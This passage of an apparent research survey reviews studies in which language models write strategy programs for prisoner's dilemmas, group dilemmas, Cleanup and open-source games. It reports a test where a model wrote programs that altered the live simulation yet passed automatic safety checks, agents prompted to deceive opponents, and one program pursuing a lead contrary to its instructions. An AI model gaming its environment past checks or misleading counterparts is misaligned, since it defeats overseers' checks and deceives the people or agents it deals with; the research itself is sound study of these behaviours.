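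The answers closely resembled strategies from the research literature. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual cooperation and otherwise defected. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, a rule that game theorists call Forgiver. The rule is generous because a constant defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, averaging 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. If the models learned such rules from texts about the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation may not carry over to a market or a negotiation that nobody has written about in this way. Results from the Prose style don't show whether it would, because the model still converts its strategy to the prisoner's dilemma at the end.

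The wording of the request also matters. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected always or almost always. "Try to get more points than the other agent" made four of the five models defect constantly. A principal could easily give either instruction without meaning to ask for aggression. The good results of neutral programs in the 2025 study are therefore weak evidence of what principals who simply ask to win would get. However, Pal and colleagues collected single decisions, and a model that writes a complete program might plan further ahead.

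The tournament's long matches also gave players plenty of time to retaliate. A constant defector averages 1.8 points per round against tit for tat in a five-round match, compared with 1.004 in the tournament's longer matches, so agents that meet only briefly would have more to gain from defecting. The simulated populations were also unusually uniform, since all players in a run used programs from the same model and prompt style. Real principals would use a mixture of models, and someone could reintroduce aggressive strategies after they had died out.

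A deployed agent's strategy would also normally contain coding errors made by the agent's own model. Fixing these errors by hand, as in the 2025 study, probably makes cooperation look more reliable than it would be in practice, because a bug that makes a program defect once can set off a long exchange of retaliation. Willis and colleagues did not fix such errors in their 2026 study, which also moved from pairs to groups. In a group, a program can't punish one defector without hurting everyone else, and selfish strategies came to dominate in larger groups.

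## Group dilemmas with hundreds of written strategies

In 2026, Willis and colleagues studied situations such as many AI assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity, where each user gains by taking more but everyone suffers if all do. They used three small, inexpensive models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games, for a total of 9,216. The selfish prompts asked for a strategy that was "selfish", "individualistic", "opportunistic" or "self-interested", and the collective prompts asked for one that was "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial". Each model coded its own strategies, including those with faulty logic.

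### Three games for groups

In each of 20 rounds, every player either cooperates or defects. Let *n* be the number of players and *c* the number who cooperate in a round.

In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round and either keeps it (defects) or contributes it to a common fund (cooperates). The fund doubles and all players share it equally. If *c* of the *n* players cooperate, each cooperator gets 2*c*/*n* and each defector gets 2*c*/*n* + 1. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

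In a group of 4, a contributed unit returns 2/4 = 0.5 to its giver, so keeping it gains 0.5. In a group of 64, it returns only 2/64, about 0.03, so keeping it gains 0.97. Retaliation is also weaker in the larger group. In a group of 4, one player who stops contributing in response lowers the defector's payoff by 0.5, which cancels the gain. In a group of 64, 31 players would have to stop contributing to cancel it.

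In the collective risk game, if at least half of the players contribute, the group avoids a disaster and everyone receives 2. Each defector gets 1 more whether or not the group avoids the disaster. With four players, the payoffs are as follows.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | – |

The group does best when exactly two players contribute. In a single round, this is a Nash equilibrium, but so is nobody contributing, and the players have no way to agree on which two should contribute.

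In the common pool game, the players harvest a stock, such as a forest, which starts at its capacity of 4*n*. When the stock is *S*, a cooperator takes *S*/(2*n*) and a defector takes twice as much. The remainder *L* then grows to *L* + 2*L*(1 − *L*/(4*n*)), up to the capacity. If all cooperate, each takes 2 and the stock recovers fully. If all defect, each takes 4, leaving nothing to grow back.

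A player who always defects among three who always cooperate earns about 46 over 20 rounds, compared with the 40 it would earn by cooperating, while the others drop to 23 each. In a group of 64, a lone defector barely affects the stock and can take nearly 4 every round.

Willis and colleagues compared the games by measuring welfare on a scale from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest. In the public goods game, this percentage equals the share of moves that are cooperative. In the collective risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%, because the group would earn even less if 31 players contributed in vain.

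### Behaviour after every possible history

In the first analysis, Willis and colleagues ran each program through the 5,461 histories of a seven-round game with four players. Many programs use chance, so the researchers repeated each history 30 times and recorded how often the program cooperated. These 5,461 cooperation rates make up the program's behavioural fingerprint. The table gives averages of these rates.

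| Model and disposition | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

These averages mostly reflect the last round, because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to it. Selfish programs almost always defect in the last round, so their averages understate how much they cooperate before it. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs average 14% cooperation, but in every earlier round they cooperate far more than the other models' selfish programs.

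Gemini's collective programs are less cooperative than Claude's and GPT's in every game. In the public goods game, they resemble a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the last round, while Claude's and GPT's are closer to a rule that cooperates if at least one did. The principal's choice of disposition therefore makes less difference with Gemini than with the other models.

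The choice of word can also matter. In the common pool game, programs written for the word "collective" were on average closer to the selfish programs than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". This was true of all three models, though the difference was small for GPT.

### Welfare as the selfish share grows

In the second analysis, Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and collective programs written by the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. For each mixture, they drew programs at random and played the game 200 times.

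In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the collective share fell to around 40%. One of GPT's programs, the one closest to the average of its collective programs, helps to explain such a sudden drop. Its logic amounts to this:

```python
def benevolent(my_moves, others_cooperating, n):
    if len(my_moves) == 0:
        return "C"
    cooperators = others_cooperating[-1] + (my_moves[-1] == "C")
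    return "C" if cooperators >= n / 2 else "D"
```

The program cooperates as long as at least half of the group, including itself, cooperated in the last round. If 32 copies play with 32 constant defectors, the copies cooperate to the end. With 31 copies and 33 defectors, the first round is one cooperator short of half, so the copies defect from then on. The groups in the experiment contained many different rules, so their tipping point was less exact.

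Selfish majorities of GPT programs scored close to the minimum, while Gemini's programs kept welfare fairly high even in entirely selfish groups. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the Gemini programs' greater willingness to cooperate, especially in the first round.

In the collective risk game, groups did best when about half of their programs were collective. When the share was higher, too many players contributed. Claude's groups reached high welfare with about 40% collective programs, GPT's with 45% and Gemini's with 50%. Below these shares, welfare fell faster in larger groups.

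Gemini's good result did not hold for large groups in the common pool game. Its programs did well in groups of 4 whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64, even groups made up entirely of its collective programs reached only 50% of the welfare scale. Entirely collective groups of Claude's or GPT's programs did well at every size. Tests in small groups alone would not have revealed Gemini's weakness.

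### Imitation among 512 users

The third analysis simulated 512 users who each choose a model and a disposition, then copy users who seem to do better. In each generation, the simulation puts users into random groups until everyone has played four games. Each user then compares total payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with one other random user. If the other user's payoff is higher by *d* (or lower, in which case *d* is negative), the first user copies the other's model and disposition with probability

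1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)).

The number β, set to 1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly payoffs affect copying. A user copies another with an equal payoff half the time, and even the largest possible payoff gap raises this probability only to 73%. In a public goods group of 64, a constant defector earns 1 point per round more than a constant cooperator, or 0.34 on the rescaled range. If the two compare results, the cooperator switches with probability 58% and the defector with probability 42%. This bias can add up over the 2,000 generations of each simulation. Occasional random changes kept any model or disposition from disappearing permanently.

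The rule assumes that users can see one another's model, disposition and payoff, but not the program. As in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, a user who copies another therefore copies only the request and gets a random program of the new kind. The simulated users also have no brand loyalty or switching costs.

The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common choice |
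|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

In groups of 64, selfish users made up at least 81% of the population in every game. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23%, no better than if nobody had ever contributed.

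Smaller groups did better, but not always because users chose collective strategies. In the common pool game with groups of 4, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the selfish and collective dispositions. When the researchers raised β to 4, 87% of users chose selfish Gemini programs and welfare rose to 94%. A population in which most users ask for selfish programs can still do well if the programs the model writes are only mildly selfish.

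Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some happen to contain only collective players, who earn a lot and attract imitators. One of their checks makes this doubtful. When users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, such luck should have averaged out, but the collective share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common pool game. A simpler explanation is that in a small group, each player gets back more of what they contribute and is more affected by others' reactions.

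Large groups still did poorly when the researchers changed β. In groups of 64, between 23% and 36% of users were collective at the lower value of 0.25, and between 3% and 6% were at the higher value of 4. Welfare never exceeded 26%.

### What the results depend on

Some of the effect of group size comes from the payoffs. The multiplier in the public goods game stayed at 2, so a contribution returned less to its giver in a larger group. A multiplier of 32 would have kept the return on a contributed unit at 0.5 in a group of 64. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from the number of players and how much from the weaker incentive. The fixed multiplier does seem realistic for a shared resource whose benefits don't grow with the number of users.

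Willis and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort to control costs, and did not repeat the study at higher effort. More reasoning might produce better collective strategies, but it might also produce more effective free-riding. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models free-rode more in public goods games.

Players in the collective risk game are anonymous and can't communicate, so they can't reward or punish particular players or agree on who should contribute. If each contributed with probability one half, a group of 4 would avoid the disaster 69% of the time and a group of 64 only 55%. If they could take turns, they could avoid it every time with no wasted contributions. The study therefore doesn't show that large groups of assistants must fail if they have reputations or can negotiate, and Willis and colleagues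 call for work on such mechanisms.

The length of the game matters most in small common pool groups. Over 20 rounds, the lone defector described earlier gains from defecting because the stock takes time to shrink. From round 13 it earns less than 2 per round, and after about 50 rounds it would have been better off cooperating. But in a group of 64, a lone defector would gain at any game length. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a known last round encourages defection at the end.

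Huynh and colleagues studied direct play in a different collective risk game, in which players could see each other's contributions. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability *p*. The group does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half and exactly 120 when *p* is above one half.

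Four of the five models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 20.9 units even when there was no risk. When the prompt stated that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, its no-risk contribution fell to 0.3 units, but it still contributed 19.8 at a 10% risk. The usual prompt did not state a goal, so the contributions may have come from the wording as much as from a cooperative disposition.

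Groups of six that all used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, an open model by Alibaba, replaced one of the six, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Seeing each player's contributions didn't protect the group, since nobody could respond to a shortfall in the last round.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation. In a population of six, which formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, it favoured Gemini when the risk was 50% or 90%. This is consistent with the results of Willis and colleagues, because the larger population still played in groups of six.

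### One program for every player

The games so far offer only a few choices per round. In Gathering and Cleanup, players move around a map over many steps, so researchers call these games sequential social dilemmas. In Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes rivals. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. A player who cleans the river loses 1 point, but everyone benefits.

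In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs for both games. All ten players ran the same program for 1,000 steps. The program could read the entire map and the number of the player it was controlling, so it could give players different jobs. Each model revised its program three times, each time after receiving its code and the average reward from the latest test. In another condition, it also received measures of total reward, equality, how long the apples lasted and how peaceful the players were.

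The table gives the total reward of all ten players per step, averaged over three independent runs.

| Game and model | First program | Revised with reward only | Revised with social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

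The additional measures made the largest difference for Gemini in Cleanup. According to Gallego, having too few cleaners can produce the same low reward as having too many, but only having too few makes apples run out early, so the additional measures let the model tell which mistake it made. In the code he examined, programs written with these measures assigned more cleaners as pollution rose, while a program written from the reward alone let only four of the ten players clean. The evidence for the size of the gain is weak, however, because Gemini's scores ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with the reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the additional measures.

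In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) then let Claude Opus 4.6 redesign the procedure, including the instructions, feedback and helper functions. In Cleanup, this raised the total reward per step to between 3.1 and 3.2 for both programming models. When the goal was instead to maximise the worst-off player's reward, Claude Opus 4.6 steered the programs towards explicit fairness mechanisms, usually having players take turns at cleaning. With Gemini writing the programs, the worst-off player earned 290 points over the whole game, close to the average of 316. The total was only 1% lower than when total reward was the goal.

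Gallego points out that giving all players the same program turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. These results therefore don't show that competing principals would cooperate. A principal who could submit a separate program to Cleanup might gain by never cleaning, and neither study tested whether the shared programs could withstand such a program.

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, play Cleanup directly. It earned nothing because it fired the cleaning beam in 95.8% of its moves without ever turning to face the dirt. Small models became competent after Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that offered them a menu of larger actions, such as cleaning a particular patch, and the researchers trained them to choose from it. In a cooking game, however, teams trained this way sometimes earned a high reward while one of the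 two players did all the work.

Gallego found no evidence that programs exploited flaws in the environment during the ordinary experiments in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. In a separate test, he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for such flaws, and it wrote five programs that altered the simulation instead of playing by its rules. All five passed the automatic safety checks. They raised one player's reward by up to 59 times and could also improve the social measures, so those measures wouldn't have exposed the cheating. The programs could do this because they received the live simulation, which they could change, when they only needed to read it. An operator could fix this flaw by giving each program a separate copy.

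## Language models writing programs for open-source games

The programs in the last two sections received a record of past moves but not the opponent's code. In an open-source game they would receive both, and the theory assumes that someone can write a program that uses the code well. In a December 2025 study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can write such programs. They measured how well models predict a strategy from its code, had one model write programs that could read each other's code, and calculated which instructions would spread in a population.

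### Predicting a strategy from its code

In SPARC, the prediction test mentioned earlier, models had to predict whether each of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The programs come from the Axelrod-Python library and average 76 lines.

Many strategies in the library have well-known names, so a model might recognise one without following its logic. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore made two altered versions of each program. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the strategy's name with a meaningless label. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of functions, variables and inputs. Tit for tat, as written in the first section, might then look like this:

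```python
def q7(x1, x2):
    if len(x2) == 0:
        return "C"
    return x2[-1]
```

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models. "Answer only" means the model had to reply with just yes or no. "Step by step" means the prompt told it to write out its reasoning first. The two reasoning models at the top reason before answering in both cases.

| Model | Original names | Masked | Obfuscated |
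|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answer only | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| Kimi K2, step by step | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K2, answer only | 80.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answer only | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the score of every model tested with and without it, and almost doubled Mistral Small's. Obfuscating the names in the code made little difference to the best models. The score of o4-mini fell by 3.4 points, or about eight programs. The standard error of a score near 88% is about 2 points, so the ranking of the top few models is unreliable.

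Of the 239 programs, the 85 that use chance were harder to predict, partly because the correct answer can itself depend on chance. For example, a program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting 60% of the time. If a single run decides whether it counts as cooperative, the same program could be labeled either way.

### How good 88% is

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many of the programs cooperate for all ten rounds, which makes these scores hard to judge. On the masked code, o4-mini was wrong 12% of the time. If 60% of the programs cooperated in every round, a model that always predicted this would be wrong 40% of the time, and o4-mini would have made 70% fewer errors. If 80% did, o4-mini would have made only 40% fewer.

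The lowest score in the table gives a rough lower bound on the missing baseline, the score from always giving the more common answer. A model that guesses with no understanding should still, on average, score at least the share of the rarer answer. Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original code. Unless it was systematically wrong, the rarer answer is therefore correct for at most about 40% of the programs, which puts the baseline at about 60% or more. The best models clearly beat 60%. How far they beat the actual baseline is unknown, but anyone could find out by running the 239 programs.

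The question is also narrow. The answer is yes for both tit for tat and a program that always cooperates, although only tit for tat retaliates. The opponent is always the same simple program, so a model never has to predict what happens when two programs read each other. In slides about the study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner answer "Yes!" to whether AI systems can reason about strategic code. That is fair for this question, but a player in an open-source game needs to know how the other program will respond to their own.

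### Cooperating with a similar program

Tennenholtz's exact-copy program cooperates only if the two texts are identical, so even an extra space prevents cooperation. In a side experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 for a more tolerant program that searches the opponent's code for keywords and patterns and cooperates if the code seems similar enough. In each of ten trials, two agents wrote their programs separately, and the programs played 20 rounds.

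Cooperation between the programs was very stable once it had started, but it often didn't start. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). They cooperated in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation, but in only 37 of the other 94, which were in the first round or after a round with a defection.

It is doubtful whether reading the code helped. The prompt encouraged the model to start by cooperating and suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored the code and played tit for tat would have cooperated in all 400 moves. The experiment also had no opponents that looked similar but defected, so it doesn't show that the programs could tell such opponents from cooperative ones.

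### Ten matches with a rewrite before each

In the main experiment, both players were agents based on Kimi K2, an open model from 2025. Each run had ten matches. Before every match, each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python function, which took as input both sides' moves, its own source code and the opponent's current source code. From the second match on, each agent also had the results so far and the program its opponent had used in the previous match.

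A submitted program could read the opponent's current program during the match, and the model that wrote it could read the opponent's old program between matches. Only reading during the match makes this an open-source game in Tennenholtz's sense.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three aims. Plain agents had to maximise their final score and defend it. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score in the most cooperative way, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive agents had to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent where that helped. The researchers ran each of the six possible pairings of these types ten times.

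All three types of agent also had to design "a winning strategy". Pal and colleagues found that asking models to outscore the other player made most of them defect constantly, so the phrase "winning strategy" may have made even the cooperative agents more competitive.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, in matches of ten rounds. They also played the Coin Game, which the researchers chose partly because models can't fall back on famous strategies for it.

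In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move at the same time on a small grid. The edges wrap around, so a player who leaves on the right reappears on the left. There is always one red and one blue coin on the grid, and whenever a player collects one, it reappears at a random place. Any coin is worth 1 point to the player who takes it, but if it has the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. (These are the rules in the model's instructions. The main text of the study mentions the point only for coins of a player's own colour.)

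Suppose each player collects two coins. If both take only their own colour, each ends with 2 points. If each takes one coin of each colour, each gains 2 points and loses 2, ending with 0. Players are still tempted to take both colours because they can collect coins faster that way. A program that the researchers published uses a three-by-three grid, where four of the other eight squares are one move from the player and four are two moves away. A player's own coin is therefore 1.5 moves away on average, while the nearer of the two coins is only about 1.2 moves away.

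### Which agents earned more

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chart the payoffs for each pairing and describe them in the text without giving numbers. All three types of agent generally earned most against cooperative agents. Plain agents did best in the Coin Game, while in the prisoner's dilemma the ranking depended on the opponent. Plain and deceptive agents both exploited cooperative ones, to a degree the researchers call moderate. Despite their instructions, deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

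In the prisoner's dilemma, the known length of the match could account for some of this exploitation. A program that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth beats tit for tat 32 to 27, whereas each would score 30 if both cooperated throughout. This requires no deception, and the study doesn't separate last-round defections from the rest.

### How much the programs read each other

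To measure how much a submitted program used its opponent's code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner borrowed a technique from computer security called taint analysis. Their tool marks the input that contains the opponent's code, then marks every variable whose value depends on it, and follows the marks into function calls and conditions. This program shows what the tool would find:

```python
def cautious(my_moves, their_moves, my_source, their_source):
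    suspicious = "D" in their_source
    if len(their_moves) == 0:
        return "D" if suspicious else "C"
    return their_moves[-1]
```

The tool would mark `their_source`, then `suspicious`, and then the choice of the opening move. A program with more such uses scores higher, although the paper gives no exact formula. The score shows that a program uses the code, not that it understands it. For example, two copies of the program above would defect for a whole match, because each finds the letter D in the other's code, opens with a defection and then copies the other's last move.

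In both games, the score was highest in the first match and then dropped sharply. But the agents kept reacting to each other. From the second match on, a separate model judged only 9.9% of programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The researchers conclude that the agents stopped writing programs that read the opponent's code during play and instead adjusted their programs between matches. That makes sense, since in the first match an agent has no earlier program to study, so only its submitted program can react to the opponent's code.

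Both players rewrite their programs at the same time, so a program written against the opponent's last version may meet a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial information about the opponent's program is useless if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other program learns about it. The pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

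A player who sees only last week's program can't be sure what the opponent will do today, because the opponent can submit a different one. In the experiment, players could still retaliate in later rounds and matches, and this was probably the main influence on play once the programs read less code. If so, the later matches are more like ordinary repeated games with programs disclosed in between than like the games in Tennenholtz's theory.

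Similarly, in a 2013 tournament of programs written by people, every program received its opponent's source code, but the top three entries ignored it and played at random (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*).

### Simpler programs in one game, longer ones in the other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also measured how complicated the programs were. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program. It is 1 for the constant defector in the first section and 2 for tit for tat. Halstead effort estimates how hard the code is to understand, based on its operators and the values they act on.

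In the prisoner's dilemma, complexity and the reading score both fell steadily over the ten matches. According to the researchers, the agents found that simple variants of tit for tat were nearly optimal and dropped the code that analysed the opponent. Both declines may therefore largely reflect the same deletions. In the Coin Game, complexity rose as the programs took more account of distances and the opponent's likely moves, then dipped slightly at the end.

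In one published Coin Game program, written by a deceptive agent, the player tries each possible move, predicts the opponent's reply and picks the move that gives it the largest lead, although the agent had been instructed to maximise its own score. The prediction also appears to contain a bug. The agent correctly wrote in its analysis that the opponent usually goes for its own red coin, but the code passes the coins to the prediction in the wrong order, so the simulated opponent prefers the blue one. The agent openly stated in its written plan that it was aiming for the largest lead, so a principal who read the plan could have noticed the change, but finding the bug required reading the code.

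### What the judge found

GPT-4o judged how each program related to the opponent's previous one. It received the agent's written strategy and program, and the opponent's from the match before, then answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the agent had developed its program independently, tried to exploit a weakness, defended against the opponent's approach, copied that approach, or mainly tried to mislead.

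Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, did most of the copying, and rarely tried to exploit or mislead. Deceptive agents tried to exploit more often than the others and were the only ones that tried to mislead with any frequency. Plain agents mixed exploitation and defence. The pattern was similar in both games, so the stated aim clearly influenced what the agents tried to do.

GPT-4o's judgments are better evidence of what the agents intended than of what their programs achieved. GPT-4o could read each agent's private description of its strategy, which the opponent never received, and deceptive agents were instructed to describe their plans there. It could therefore judge a program misleading even if the opponent was not misled, and the payoffs suggest that the attempts to mislead achieved little. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report comparing GPT-4o's judgments with those of human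 readers.

### Which instruction would spread

To see which type would do well in the long run, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in a very large population. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of type *i*, and let the table *A* contain the average payoff of each type against each other type. The share then changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[(*Ax*)ᵢ − *x*ᵀ*Ax*].

Here (*Ax*)ᵢ is the average payoff of type *i* against a random member of the population, and *x*ᵀ*Ax* is the average payoff of the whole population. A type's share of the population grows if it earns more than average. The equation printed in the study lacks the square brackets, which must be a misprint, since without them the shares would no longer add up to 1.

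The study doesn't include its payoff table, but two strategies from the first section show how the equation works. In ten-round matches, they earn these average payoffs per round.

| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If tit for tat and constant defection each make up half of the population, they earn 1.95 and 1.20 on average, so the population average is 1.575. The share of tit for tat grows at a rate of 0.5 × (1.95 − 1.575) = 0.1875. It rises from 50% to about 51.9% after a time step of 0.1 and continues towards 100%. But if tit for tat starts below 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, it earns less than constant defection and disappears. Both uniform populations are stable, and the starting mixture determines which one emerges.

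Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, however, plain agents took over from every starting mixture. They suggest that cooperative agents survive in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to program, while a good cooperative strategy for the Coin Game has to deal with movement and timing.

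However, the labels describe the prompts, not what the programs did. A stable population of agents labeled "deceptive" might cooperate with each other most of the time. Willis and colleagues' "aggressive" programs became much more cooperative after refinement, and it isn't clear from the written results here whether anything similar happened.

The stability of the cooperative population also depends on just two average payoffs. The population can resist a small group of deceptive agents if cooperative agents earn more against each other than deceptive agents earn against them. Both averages come from a limited number of matches, but replicator dynamics treats them as exact and, unlike the Moran process in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, leaves out chance. The listed settings also use 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for these payoffs instead of the earlier ten. A last-round defection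 matters less in a longer match, so the selection results don't follow directly from the payoffs in the earlier repeated games.

### Whether the agents reached program equilibria

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount by switching to another program that the rules allow. To support the claim, a researcher would have to fix one player's program, search for the program that does best against it, and report how much better that program does than the other player's current one.

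The selection analysis compares the average payoffs of only three kinds of agent. It can show that neither of the other two would do better in a given population, but a program outside the three groups might. In the table above, for example, a population of tit for tat is stable when the only alternative is constant defection, which earns 1.4 per round against tit for tat, while tit for tat earns 3.0. But a program that defects only in the last round earns 3.2 and could invade. A program that read its opponent's code might spot the planned defection and respond in advance, but the submitted programs had mostly moved away from reading code.

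A gain of 0.2 points per round may be small enough to call the result approximate, but the study gives no threshold and doesn't measure any gains. Its evidence supports the weaker claim that some of the three instructions hold up against the other two when Kimi K2 writes the programs.

Transparency alone does not explain the agents' cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study by Hutter in which agents trained by trial and error did not settle on cooperation, even though they were transparent to each other.

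The researchers name several other limits. They tested only two games with two players each, and assumed that each player could see the other's complete code, which real opponents may not allow. The models had probably read about the prisoner's dilemma during training. The researchers recommend programs partly because people can verify them formally, but they didn't verify any. Their experiments cost less than $50 in total, so it would be cheap to repeat them with the much stronger models of 2026 and add a search for better programs.

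### Searching for a better reply

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a search at about the same time, in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Their method keeps the opponent's program fixed while a language model writes a reply to it. The model then revises the reply several times, using the payoffs from test games and the results of automatic error checks. The players take turns doing this. If the model can't find an improvement for either player, the two programs are in equilibrium with respect to its own search, although a better programmer might still find a change that raises a player's payoff.

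Lin and colleagues report that the method works well in several simple coordination games and in Level-Based Foraging, where players on a grid gather food together. The main difficulty in these games is agreeing on what to do, so they are a weaker test of cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by defecting even when the other cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, considered only deviations within a fixed library of programs. They calculated the equilibria and replicator dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma for that library, varying how much each program could learn about its opponent. When programs could learn more, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium and selection favoured more cooperation. These results hold for this library, but adding another program could change them.

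They also settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, at least for their own proof system. When "defect unless proof of cooperation" plays "cooperate unless proof of defection", the first program defects and the second cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

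### Letting a model read the strategy during play

Glass argues that a practical entrant in an open-source game would submit a program that sends the opponent's code to a language model and acts on the model's summary. Because such a program would do little itself, Glass leaves it out. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the tournament described earlier, players submit strategies in ordinary language and a model applies them.

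In the version that Glass analysed, each of nine strategies decided, for every strategy including a copy of itself, whether to split 60 units equally or take them all. A strategy that receives *v* units scores ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit adds less to the score than the one before. Taking everything scores 4.11, and splitting gives each side 3.43. Splitting therefore lowers the giver's score by 0.68 and raises the receiver's by 3.43, about five times as much.

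Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions. The highest-scoring strategy, which shares only with those who would share with it, got 59.1 points in total. The strategy that always shares got 48.1, and the one that always takes got 40.4. Always sharing did badly partly because three of the conditional strategies took from it for being unconditional, which bears on Oesterheld's doubts about exploiting naive cooperators. But Glass chose the nine strategies, and always sharing would have lost fewer points if fewer of them had punished unconditional sharing.

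The same five-to-one ratio makes it important for a strategy to be easy to understand. A cooperative strategy loses 3.43 points if another player's model misreads it and takes from it, but only 0.68 if it shares with a player it should have refused.

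## Programs written to beat a growing set of opponents

If two players take turns writing the best reply to each other's current program, as in the method of Lin and colleagues, they can cycle through the same programs. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by keeping the earlier strategies and looking for a reply to a mixture of them. Researchers have since had language models write these replies as programs.

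### One cycle by hand

PSRO starts with at least one strategy and repeats four steps.

1. Play the strategies in the set against one another and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks a strategy from the set, and calculate its Nash equilibrium. The result is a mixture, with a probability for each strategy.
3. Look for a best response to this mixture among all possible strategies, including those outside the set.
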